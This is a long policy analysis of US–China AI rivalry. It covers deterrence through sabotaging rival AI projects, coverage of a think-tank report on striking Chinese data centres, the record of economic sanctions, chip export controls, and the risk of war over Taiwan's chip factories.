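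The lowest rungs of the ladder are the easiest for governments to use because cyberattacks are already normal in international politics. But those rungs are also the least likely to delay a rival for long. Physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects would break with present practice, and Delaney thinks the Chinese government might not rethink its policies quickly enough to carry them out. But he notes that ideas about strategy can change fast, and gives the example of mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

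### Would a standoff be desirable?

To judge the recommendation, Delaney compares three futures. In the first, sabotage leads to nuclear war. In the second, the United States and China negotiate a long joint slowdown, which gives researchers more time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. In the third, China never intervenes and the United States reaches superintelligence alone. Reasonable people can rank these futures differently, depending on how bad they think nuclear war would be, how hard they think alignment is, and how they feel about sharing the future with China.

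A simple example shows how much those opinions matter. Suppose a good future led by the United States is worth 1, a good future shared with China is worth 0.8, and nuclear war and a failure of alignment are each worth zero. Suppose also that the chance of solving alignment is 80 per cent with a slowdown and 50 per cent in a race. A negotiated slowdown is then worth 0.64 and a race 0.5, so the standoff is better if its chance of ending in nuclear war is below about 22 per cent. If the race had a 70 per cent chance of solving alignment, it would be worth 0.7, and the standoff would be worse even with no risk of war.

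People who prefer the standoff and people who prefer the race should want nearly opposite policies. According to Delaney, someone who favours MAIM might put data centres in remote places, so that sabotage would kill fewer people, and deliberately keep cybersecurity below the strongest level, so that rivals could monitor the work and interfere without missiles. Someone who favours an American lead might protect data centres heavily, promise severe retaliation, and try to convince China that the United States wouldn't use its lead to crush it. Both could support research on alignment and verification.

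The advice to leave AI projects somewhat vulnerable has a serious drawback unrelated to China. Criminals and terrorists could exploit the same weaknesses, which would make it harder for a government to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors, another of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's aims. An American company would also find it hard to justify deliberately weak security to its shareholders.

### When the United States considers stopping China

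*Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asks how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote the report. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, but doesn't predict that it will arrive.

Stokes makes nine recommendations, none of which is to bomb China. He wants the US government to run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. He also wants Washington to discuss AGI with China through diplomatic channels, track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, keep American resources out of Chinese AI, and cushion the technology's effects on society.

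In the body of the report, Stokes discusses force as an option for whichever state falls behind. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes passages in which he considers sabotage through infiltration or cyberattack and suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He puts missiles and bombs last, calling them the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation.

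The press made this sound more like a plan. TechRadar reported in its headline that Stokes advised bombing Chinese data centres, and in its article that he suggested escalating rapidly if cyberattacks fail, but the sentence it quotes only ranks bombing as the last and riskiest option. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, also writes that Stokes begins by assuming AGI is inevitable, but Stokes adopted that premise for the sake of analysis, not as a forecast. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), is more accurate, because an exercise on how to intervene would presumably include strikes among the options.

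Stokes himself gives reasons to hesitate. His report, like CSET's, argues that success in AI wouldn't automatically bring power. He also divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. These phases might blur together if nobody can tell exactly when AGI arrives. Officials in his exercise would therefore face the same problem over red lines as a Chinese government following MAIM. They would also have an alternative to force, because stealing a finished system could restore the balance without destroying anything.

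Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called the report "highly inflammatory" and compared talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It treated the report as evidence that American efforts to contain Chinese technology were moving from rules towards "fantasies of force". It also stressed the think tank's links to the US government, since its co-founder Kurt Campbell later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House.

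Some of this was unfair to Stokes. At an online event he had spoken of working backwards "from the science to the policy implications", which Global Times took as an admission that he had set out to influence policy. He was comparing AGI with nuclear weapons, which policymakers had to understand before they could decide what to do about them. But the newspaper was right that he had openly discussed strikes and that his ideas could reach officials, as think tank reports are meant to.

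The episode is a small test of what happens when people discuss such threats in public. Under MAIM, the prospect of sabotage can restrain a rival only if the rival knows sabotage is possible, so some publicity should help. Global Times showed no sign of wanting China to slow down. It wrote that China "will not let this fantasy succeed" and called for open international cooperation on AI. However, one newspaper's response is weak evidence of what the government thinks, and a deterred government would be unlikely to announce it. The response does show how easily people abroad can mistake a proposal to study an attack for a plan to launch one. An American reader might well react the same way to a Chinese report on how to stop American AI.

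### Data centres as targets in war

Governments have already attacked data centres during a war. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain while fighting the United States. TechRadar adds that the attacks knocked American warfighting capabilities offline, but this is a passing remark in an article about something else, which is weak evidence for such a large claim. In April, the Washington Times (2026) cited analysts who said that both the United States and Iran had attacked data centres in the Persian Gulf region. One strike early in the conflict hit a centre that handled banking transactions, which the newspaper's sources described as the main means of paying Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

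We can learn fairly little about MAIM from these attacks. The countries were already fighting, and nothing in these accounts suggests that either was trying to stop the other from developing advanced AI. Amazon's sites were also in smaller states close to Iran, whereas an attacker trying to stop the American or Chinese AI programme would have to strike the territory of a nuclear power.

The Revolutionary Guard's reported threat against Stargate, a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates, is a closer parallel. According to The Washington Times, the Guard threatened to hit the site if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid. This was deterrence by punishment, and it didn't require Iran to believe that Stargate would produce superintelligence, only that the Americans and their partners would hate to lose it. As data centres become more valuable, states will have more reason to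 threaten them in disputes that have nothing to do with AI.

A war that began over something else could also remove much of the restraint on attacking AI projects. Delaney remarks that strikes on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. China would still fear nuclear escalation, but it would no longer have to start a war to delay American AI.

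## Would sanctions and economic losses still deter?

An attack can be ruinous for the attacker even if it never leads to nuclear war. Fighting interrupts trade and frightens investors, and other countries may respond with sanctions, restrictions on trade or finance meant to change a government's behaviour. If leaders expect these losses, they work as deterrence by punishment. A government that expects AI to transform its economy might dismiss such losses as small and temporary, or think it has far more to lose than before.

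### How well do sanctions work?

The best-known count of sanctions covers 224 episodes between 1914 and 2014. In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, the economist Gary Hufbauer says that about a third of them succeeded. He admits that the standard for success is lenient, because the government imposing sanctions only had to get part of what it wanted, with the sanctions contributing substantially to that result.

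Sanctions have done worst in the cases that most resemble a great-power conflict. They helped disrupt foreign military adventures in 4 of 10 attempts before 1970, but in none of the 10 since. Ten cases is a small sample, and if sanctions worked a quarter of the time, there would still be about a 1 in 18 chance of ten failures in a row. Sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases against friendly countries but only 18 per cent against antagonists, and most of the successes against antagonists also involved force or the threat of it. Autocracies gave way less often than democracies. In the great majority of cases the target was much smaller than the country imposing sanctions, so the record is a poor guide to what would happen if the United States and China sanctioned each other.

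Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, examined an earlier version of the same count, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five. In his view, force had settled 18 of the others, eight showed no evidence that the target had made the concessions demanded, six weren't economic sanctions, and three were impossible to judge. He thinks sanctions usually fail because nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship, modern states find substitutes for what they have lost, and unpopular rulers push the burden onto their opponents. But Pape was asking whether sanctions work by themselves. A government planning an attack would also have to expect armed resistance, and the two together might deter it.

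Both counts also leave out most of the cases in which the threat alone deterred. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) found that American sanctions since the late 1970s have not stopped nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but that the threat of them has deterred other states from starting one. Suppose 50 governments would like a nuclear weapon and the threat of sanctions dissuades 40. The ten that go ahead are the ones that care least about sanctions, so sanctions might fail in all ten cases even though the policy worked on four-fifths of the governments. Similarly, nobody can count the invasions that leaders decided against because they would have been too expensive.

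The threats that Miller studied deterred states that depended on the United States for both trade and protection, such as South Korea and Taiwan. China and the United States trade with each other, but neither relies on the other for protection. American influence of this kind may be declining even over weaker states. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) blame a worsening balance of power, political polarisation at home and a loss of legitimacy abroad.

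Governments also may not weigh sanctions as carefully as the theory requires. If they do, threats should succeed more often when sanctions would cost the threatening country little, because the target would take them more seriously. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, tested this and several similar predictions and found no support for them. They conclude that the two sides seem to take very little notice of each other. If they are right, new beliefs about AI may change how governments respond to sanctions less than the theory implies.

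### What happened to Russia

In 2014 Hufbauer graded the sanctions over Russia's annexation of Crimea a marginal failure, though he took some consolation that Vladimir Putin's ambitions did not, for the moment, extend to all of Ukraine. Putin invaded in 2022 despite those sanctions, and much broader ones have not made him stop.

Western governments predicted early in the war that sanctions would crash the Russian economy, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Russian economy in 2025* (2025). The economy shrank in 2022 but then grew by more than 4 per cent in each of the next two years, as The Moscow Times' *Russia's Economy in 2026* (2026) reports, largely because the government spent so much on the war. Growth has since slowed sharply, and the International Monetary Fund now forecasts 0.9 per cent for both 2026 and 2027, according to Meduza's *IMF lowers forecast for Russia's economic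 growth* (2026). In October 2026 BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, judged that Russia could still pay for the war and produce what it needed to fight it.

Sanctions have nevertheless done considerable damage to Russia's economy. Solanko, in *Rough times for the Russian economy*, says that Russia used to sell its main crude oil for $1 or $2 a barrel less than the Brent benchmark. The discount averaged $14 in 2024 and 2025 and rose above $20 after new sanctions late in 2025. The Russian government and its largest companies can no longer borrow abroad, and few if any industries have replaced imports with their own products. SAB, a Latvian intelligence service, cites Russian estimates in *Western Sanctions Cause Significant Losses for Russia’s Economy* (2026) that the country spent an extra $130 billion between 2022 and 2025 to obtain sanctioned Western goods. Averaged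 over the four years, that is roughly 1.5 per cent of annual output, which is painful but which a determined government can afford.

Nobody knows exactly how much of Russia's economic weakness is due to sanctions. Chatham House's *The ‘Fortress Russia’ economy has adapted well to pressure* (2025) estimates that the economy was about 12 per cent smaller by 2025 than it might have been, but attributes this to a decade of Putin's policies, which include much more than the conduct that led to sanctions. Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, notes that the war and changes in commodity prices affect output at the same time as sanctions.

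China has helped Russia cope with sanctions. It now accounts for about 35 per cent of Russia's foreign trade and supplies more than 60 per cent of the critical military components that reach Russia, according to FREE Network's *Russia’s Economy Reaches a Critical Stage, New Report Finds* (2026). A threat to stop buying a country's exports is also less credible when the buyer badly needs them. The disruption to energy supplies from the Iran war prevented harsher measures against Russian energy exports, according to KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026).

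Much of the harm will also come late. Dabrowski (2025), in *How resilient is Russia's economy after four years of war?*, thinks Russia still has some financial reserves and room to borrow and tax, but that its long-term prospects look much worse. A leader who expects to win a war within two years may care little about a weak economy ten years from now. Putin has also accepted losses worse than any sanctions could inflict. Fortune (2026) reports a count of as many as 450,000 Russian deaths and 1.4 million injuries. Having to sell oil cheaply is unlikely to stop a government that keeps fighting despite those casualties.

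### The price of a war over Taiwan

China is much more closely tied to the world economy than Russia, and a war over Taiwan would do far more damage. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over the island would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 per cent of global output. The estimate adds up losses from chip shortages, interrupted trade and falling financial markets. It assumes that all trade between the two countries stops and that American allies put 50 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods.

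| First-year loss of output | War | Blockade of Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |

The worldwide total overstates the deterrent because the two governments that would decide whether to fight would bear only part of the loss. The United States and China, whose economies are very roughly $30 trillion and $20 trillion, would together lose a little over $4 trillion, about two-fifths of the total. South Korea would lose 23 per cent of its output and Japan 14.7 per cent, but neither would have much say in whether China attacked.

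China's loss in a single year would be about as large as the shortfall that Russia accumulated over a decade. A blockade would reduce China's loss by only about two percentage points compared with war, so its main attraction would have to be something else, such as fewer deaths and a lower risk of escalation. The United States would lose only half as much from a blockade as from a war, which might make Washington slower to use force to break one.

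These estimates are rough, and the cost of a war could easily be higher. Bloomberg Economics assumes that neither country attacks the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons, and it leaves out the loss of Chinese critical minerals. It also warns that investors' enthusiasm for AI could make a market crash worse than it estimates. If every industry that depends on chips had to stop production, global output would fall by more than 15 per cent. The cost could also be lower if companies got through the first months with stockpiled chips, or if the fighting didn't last the full year that Bloomberg assumes.

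The economic cost of a war over Taiwan probably adds to Beijing's caution, but it is hard to tell how much of a deterrent it would be alone. When Bloomberg published a similar estimate of that cost in January 2024, *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* in The Day presented Bloomberg's argument that even those unhappiest with the present situation had reason not to risk a war. The 2026 study instead attributes Beijing's caution mainly to the risk that American intervention could defeat an invasion, which would be catastrophic for the Communist Party.

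### How expected AI could make losses look small

All of this evidence comes from times of ordinary economic growth. We can only infer how leaders would weigh sanctions if they expected transformative AI, and the figures below are illustrative.

The simplest worry is that sanctions end but a rival's lead in AI may not. Suppose sanctions would cost a country a tenth of its output for five years, and an attack has a one-in-eight chance of averting a permanent loss of output. The earlier formula gives that chance if each of its three probabilities is one half. If the government discounts the future by 1 per cent a year and gives equal weight to each percentage point of lost output, sanctions will fail to deter it once the permanent loss exceeds about 4 per cent. Anyone who expects AI to be transformative probably expects a country that falls behind to lose much more than that.

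A more impatient government, which discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, would need to fear a permanent loss of about 17 per cent. Leaders who think in decades are therefore harder to deter with temporary sanctions. But if the sanctions lasted as long as the rival's lead, the loss would have to be about 57 per cent for either government. Whether leaders expect the world to forgive them may matter more than how severe the sanctions are at first. (The sums leave out every other cost of attacking.)

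Economic penalties would deter less if they came after an AI boom. *Demonstrating Restraint* observes that if AI brings massive growth, sums that are very large by today's standards might seem trivial. The paper makes this point about an American promise not to exploit a lead in AI, but it applies equally to a threat of sanctions. An economy growing by 30 per cent a year would reach 14 times its present size in about ten years, and a fine equal to a tenth of today's output would then be less than 1 per cent of output.

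Leaders might also expect AI to make up for losses from sanctions and war. Automated researchers could design substitutes for imported parts, and automated workers could fill the jobs of people sent to fight. Automated workers would have helped Russia, where Solanko describes a severe labour shortage because the war has killed, wounded or driven abroad roughly 1.5 million people. Such expectations may be too optimistic, because the country would still have to manufacture what AI designs, and factories take time to build even if AI engineers cost nothing. But a leader deciding whether to attack will act on these expectations even if they are wrong.

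Sanctions are also slow. In Hufbauer's count, successful sanctions took 4.4 years on average, and failed ones lasted 8.5. If a government expects the balance of power to be settled within two years, most sanctions would succeed too late to matter. He recommends imposing them at full strength from the start, which makes even more sense against such a government. But countries often start with mild sanctions because they need time to win over their allies.

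A short horizon also makes a good reputation less valuable. Suppose that breaking an agreement brings a one-off gain worth three years of cooperation, but ends the cooperation for good. If there is a 90 per cent chance each year that the relationship will still matter in the next, a state can expect nine more years of cooperation on average, so it does better to keep the agreement. If AI lowers that yearly chance to 50 per cent, it can expect only one more year, so it does better to break the agreement. Breaking the agreement becomes the better choice once the yearly chance falls below 75 per cent.

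Delaney argues that a state with a decisive strategic advantage would escape sanctions and economic losses altogether. It would still lose something by becoming a feared tyrant rather than an admired source of prosperity, but according to *Demonstrating Restraint*, that loss probably wouldn't be enough to restrain it. However, few governments can count on gaining such an advantage. A government that broke its agreements while pursuing one and then failed would face all the usual penalties in a weakened state.

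### How it could make them look larger

A country that expects to become much richer also has more to lose from anything that delays its growth. Suppose a war stops growth for two years, after which growth resumes at its old rate. Output in every later year is then lower than it would have been by a fraction of

1 − 1/(1 + g)²

where g is the yearly growth rate. At 3 per cent growth, the delay makes the country about 6 per cent poorer in every later year. At 30 per cent, which is far above anything a large economy has sustained, it makes the country about 41 per cent poorer. After ten years, the country would be about 8 times as rich as today instead of about 14 times.

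A war over Taiwan could easily cause such a delay, because the island makes 62 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips. A government that expected explosive growth would then have a much stronger reason to avoid war than one that thought AI was overrated. However, faster expected growth also makes the rival's growth a more tempting target. If an attack delayed only the rival, and both economies would otherwise have grown at 30 per cent a year, the attacker's economy would end up 69 per cent larger relative to its rival's than without the attack. At 3 per cent growth, the gain would be only 6 per cent. Expected growth therefore strengthens deterrence mainly when leaders think a war would delay them at least as much as their enemy.

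Economists have a standard way to compare losses at different dates. In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save, and the answer leads to what economists now call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the interest rate at which a society would willingly give up consumption now for more later. Impatience, ρ, is how much less the society cares about the future simply because it is the future, and g is growth per person. Aversion to inequality over time, η, is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income.

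With ρ at 1 per cent and η at 1, the interest rate is 4 per cent if growth is 3 per cent, and 31 per cent if growth is 30 per cent. At 3 per cent growth, giving up $100 today is worthwhile if it brings more than about $148 in ten years. At 30 per cent growth, it has to bring about $1,500, because the people who receive the money will be so much richer than the people who gave it up.

On this reasoning, expected growth makes sanctions a stronger deterrent, provided they take effect before the growth arrives. A war would impose hardship on a generation that is still fairly poor to benefit one that expects to be rich whether or not its country wins. Losses that may look trivial after an AI boom would still matter to the people who bear them beforehand. This is another reason for those who threaten sanctions to make them take effect quickly.

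Delay also matters less under the Ramsey rule, sometimes much less. If η is 1, a two-year delay reduces welfare about nine times as much at 30 per cent growth as at 3 per cent. If η is 2, it reduces welfare only about 1.3 times as much, because being 41 per cent less rich hardly hurts people who have become extremely rich. Economists commonly use both values. Whether explosive growth gives a government a much stronger reason to avoid delay therefore depends on how much it values extra wealth for people who are already rich.

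A government that isn't sure whether the boom will come should take sanctions even more seriously. Suppose it thinks growth of 3 per cent and 30 per cent are equally likely. With η at 1, a loss of $100 in ten years matters as much as a loss of about $67 today if growth is slow, but only about $7 if growth is fast. The average is $37, and about nine-tenths of that comes from the slow-growth case. If the government attacked expecting a boom that never came, it would face the sanctions without the extra growth to offset them.

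### When leaders care about survival or rank

The Ramsey rule describes a government that wants its people to be well off and thinks each extra dollar matters less as they grow richer. Neither assumption fits a leader who fears conquest. A country can't trade a little of its survival for more income, and leaders who expect defeat in the AI race to end their state will not be swayed by the promise of prosperity in 2040. Sanctions would deter such leaders only if the sanctions also threatened the state's survival, for example by causing a revolt.

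The rule also fails if leaders care about their country's rank. A larger share of world power doesn't become less valuable as everyone gets richer, so for a government that mainly wants such a share, the growth term drops out and only impatience remains. It would give up 100 units of standing today for about 110 in ten years. It would also accept a great deal of hardship now, because it cares more about rank than about hardship. Sanctions that hurt every country equally wouldn't change its rank.

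Deterrence also depends on rulers' own interests, which can differ from their country's. If war would close the factories that a ruler's supporters depend on, economic losses could deter even a government that is indifferent to its people's welfare.

Real leaders probably care about all of these things, though outsiders can only guess how much weight they give each. Expecting transformative AI would then change both what deters them and how easily they are deterred. The more they think the contest is about survival or rank, the less they will mind losing income and the more they will mind losing the means to build AI.

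### Which sanctions would lose force?

Pape distinguishes economic sanctions, which try to hurt a country until its government gives way, from strategic embargoes, which deny an enemy particular goods to delay its military progress. A strategic embargo can work however much hardship the target is willing to endure, because a laboratory can't train a large model without chips. If leaders come to expect transformative AI, threats of hardship should therefore deter them somewhat less, and threats of an embargo should deter them more. The table applies this reasoning to particular measures. The reasoning is inference and hasn't been tested directly.

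| Measure | Likely change in force | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on consumer goods | Weaker | Leaders may think that people can wait for growth to make up the loss |
| Tariffs and limits on ordinary exports | Weaker | Lost income matters less if the expected gains are large |
| Frozen reserves and bans on lending | Weaker against a country that can pay for its own AI | Money isn't what holds its programme back |
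| Limits on chips | Stronger | Every month of delay matters more when progress is fast |
| Limits on chipmaking equipment | Stronger, but slow to take effect | Existing factories can carry on for a time |
| Limits on fuel and electrical equipment | Stronger against countries that import them | Data centres need a large and steady power supply |

Financial measures are the hardest to classify. The European Union has frozen €210 billion of Russian state assets indefinitely, according to KSE Institute. A loss that large would be serious for a government that had to buy its data centres abroad. A country that makes its own equipment and controls its own banks could probably keep its main AI projects going, although its citizens would have less to spend. Financial sanctions would do the most damage to a middle-sized country that could not enter the AI race without foreign investors.

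An embargo also has to stop goods from arriving, and most embargoes leak. If smugglers can supply as many chips as before at one and a half times the price, a government that expects explosive growth will pay it, because it wants the chips at almost any price. The embargo then works like a tariff and loses force for the same reason. Russia's experience with military components suggests that leakage is a serious problem, especially when a large economy is willing to help the target. In Hufbauer's count, sanctions meant to weaken a country's armed forces succeeded in 10 of 32 episodes, no better than the average for all sanctions.

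Even an embargo with no leaks may fail to deter. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) explains that a threat of sanctions should deter a government if it believes the threat, would lose more from the sanctions than it would gain from the prize, and can avoid the sanctions by holding back. The last condition may be hard to meet for AI. A state can show fairly clearly that it has stopped enriching uranium for a bomb, but AI has so many civilian uses that a rival could always find some reason to keep restrictions in place. If Chinese leaders thought the United States would withhold advanced chips whatever they did, the threat would no longer give them a reason to hold back.

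To deter an attack with sanctions, a government needs to keep some in reserve. A country that gets all the chips it wants would risk a long delay to its AI programme by going to war, while a country already under a strict embargo has much less to lose and also has a grievance.

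## Do chip controls and Taiwan add reasons to fight?

China has been under a partial embargo on AI chips since 2022, and most of the chips it can't buy are made in Taiwan, which it claims as its own. If the embargo slows China's AI programme, it may make the United States safer. But it may also convince Chinese leaders that they are running out of time, and give them a reason to seize or destroy Taiwan's chip factories.

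### Who makes the chips

Chips are easier to withhold than anything else an AI programme needs. Researchers can emigrate and ideas spread through published papers, but only a few companies can make advanced chips. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the leading AI chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them. Hendrycks and colleagues call AI chips the "currency of economic power". They argue that if AI agents come to do much of a country's work, its power will depend on how capable the agents are and how many chips it has to run them.

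Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chip production range from about 60 per cent to more than 90 per cent, depending on what counts as advanced. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts TSMC's share alone at over 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* (van Gerven) gives Taiwan 68 per cent of the capacity for a wider class of chips. That figure comes from a somewhat dated forecast by the research firm TrendForce, which expected the share to fall to 60 per cent in 2027 as factories opened elsewhere. TSMC's share of contract chipmakers' revenue is still growing, and reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan.

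Other companies can make chips of this quality. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips to market before TSMC. But it also describes a shortage of leading-edge capacity, so TSMC's rivals could make few extra chips if Taiwan's factories stopped.

The split of the world's AI computing power between the United States and China is harder to estimate, because companies don't disclose everything they own and smuggled chips don't appear in trade statistics. Sales give a rough idea. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centres worldwide and $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China, or a little over 2 per cent. That share understates China's access, since Chinese companies also rent computers abroad and buy chips at home. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case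 import licenses*, puts Huawei's capacity at about 750,000 chips a year, based on an unconfirmed leak.

### Four years of controls

The first Trump administration restricted sales to particular Chinese companies, notably Huawei. In 2022 the Biden administration went much further and introduced controls on advanced AI chips in general. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) quotes Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, describing the policy as a "high fence around a small yard", meaning that the United States would block only advanced technology with military uses. In January 2025 the outgoing administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The second Trump administration never enforced the rule.

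In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The chip is powerful but two generations behind Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, and Washington never agreed to sell China the generation in between. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse H200 exports and began to consider each application. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. For instance, shipments to China could not exceed half the number sent to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and eligible chips faced a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country.

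Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached Chinese companies. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips and required its own licences for imports. In August it allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were still in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

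These numbers are not very consistent. If an H200 costs about $25,000, then $2.4 billion would buy roughly 96,000 of them. That is about what China would have received if all ten approved companies had bought 10,000 each, but far less than the stock in Hong Kong. Other buyers may own much of that stock, or it may be smaller than reported.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese-owned companies more than a certain amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already running abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese-owned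 companies. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The next day Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China.

### When dependence leads to war

Most studies find that trade between two countries makes war between them slightly less likely. *Desperate Measures* (2020) notes that scholars still dispute this, partly because countries at war often keep trading. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that the effect depends on whether leaders expect trade to continue. If they do, dependence gives them a reason to keep the peace, but if they expect the other side to cut them off, it gives them a reason to fight before the losses arrive.

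*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) sets out Copeland's reasoning and several objections to it. In Copeland's example, a country that has never traded produces 100, and trade raises this to 110. But the country specialises as it trades, so if its partner then cuts it off, output falls to 85. A war that secured the trade would therefore be worth up to 25 to a country certain of being cut off, but only 5 to one that saw a 20 per cent chance of it.

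Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objects that the fall to 85 is temporary, because the country can learn to make what it used to buy and should eventually get back to 100. This is a good objection unless the country expects transformative AI soon. Chinese leaders who think they can build a complete chip industry in ten years can wait out an embargo if they expect AI to matter in 2045, but not if they expect it to settle the balance of power by 2029.

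Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis or war among great powers between 1790 and 1991 and claims that 86.7 per cent of the relevant cases support his theory. Benjamin Fordham replies that a sample of crises and the years before them leaves out countries that stayed at peace, such as Britain and the United States after 1896. Such a sample can't show how often a country expects to lose its trade but doesn't turn to violence. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) adds that theories like Copeland's don't explain where leaders' expectations come from. That gap matters less for chips, because the US government publishes its restrictions on them.

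Another reviewer, Richard Maass, points out that most of the wars Copeland studies started because two great powers wanted to control the same region, which each thought it needed for growth, and not because one great power stopped selling to another. Maass means this as a criticism of a theory about trade between two countries, but it makes the cases more relevant to Taiwan.

### The oil embargo of 1941

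Copeland writes most about Japan's attack on the United States. In July 1941 Japan, already at war in China, occupied the south of French Indochina. The United States responded with an embargo that cut off 80 per cent of Japan's oil. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), Washington wanted Japan to leave both Indochina and China before trade could resume. Japan's leaders decided instead to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, and attacked Pearl Harbor to protect that operation. They knew they would probably lose a long war against a country with ten times their industry, but they thought that their chances were getting worse and that war was coming anyway.

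American officials had expected the embargo to restrain Japan. Dean Acheson, then at the State Department, said that no rational Japanese could think an attack on the United States would end in anything but disaster. The war did end in disaster for Japan, but its leaders had been comparing war with the loss of their empire or the slow collapse of their economy.

A country already under embargo can still have a reason to attack soon if it is living off its stocks, because it becomes less able to fight as they run down. Japan attacked more than four months after the embargo against it began. This seems to count against Copeland, since Shea says that a country that fights because it expects an embargo should attack before the embargo begins. But Japan still had oil in storage, and every month of waiting used up fuel that its navy would need.

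Record thinks Japanese aggression in Asia, which prompted the embargo, was a deeper cause than the embargo itself. Lehmann (2009) finds that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of an American policy dating from the years after the First World War, so the Japanese were right that Washington meant to exploit their dependence. Fordham suspects that Japan's domestic politics also mattered. Assassinations had helped produce leaders who would rather risk defeat than give up great-power status, and different leaders might have chosen differently.

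Writers on China often make the comparison with Japan. ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, an interview with the author of a history of sanctions, likens the circle of countries that squeezed Japan to those that now restrict chips. It also discusses "temporal claustrophobia", the feeling among leaders that their time is running out. Short AI timelines could easily produce that feeling. In other respects the comparison is poor:

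| | Japan and oil, 1941 | China and AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to existing supplies | Ships and aircraft burn them | Chips keep working for years |
| Domestic production | Almost none | Substantial, though less advanced |
| What a conqueror could gain | Oil wells that it could repair and use | Factories that would need foreign machines, materials and engineers |
| Strength relative to the United States | About a tenth of its industry | An economy roughly two-thirds as large |
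| Nuclear weapons | None | Both sides have them |
| What would end the restrictions | Withdrawal from Indochina and China | Unclear |

The last row is the least reassuring. Japan could have regained its oil by making concessions, though its leaders thought them unbearable. It's unclear whether any concession would get China the best American chips. But China has turned away many of the chips it was allowed to buy, leaving 600,000 in a warehouse, which suggests it isn't desperate for them.

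### Do the factories protect Taiwan?

Taiwanese commentators and officials speak of a "silicon shield", the idea that China won't invade because the fighting would ruin an industry that its own economy depends on. DW says that chips make up about a fifth of Taiwan's output and are the basis of this shield, though they also make the island a chokepoint for the rest of the world. China can't expect to capture the factories in working order, because they depend on a constant supply of foreign parts and expertise, many of their engineers might flee, and either side might wreck them to keep the other from using them.

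The chip controls have weakened this protection as far as AI is concerned. China can't buy the best chips Taiwan makes, so it would lose little if Taiwan stopped making them, and most of the damage to AI would fall on the United States. China would still lose the ordinary chips that go into phones, cars and machinery, and a war would probably cost it about a tenth of its economic output in the first year.

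A country that is behind in computing power might gain relative to its rival if both lost Taiwan's factories, which could give it a motive to attack even if it acquired no chips. It wouldn't have to conquer the island, since a blockade or a few missiles could stop production. This argument is an inference from how the industry works, and nothing cited here shows that Chinese leaders accept it.

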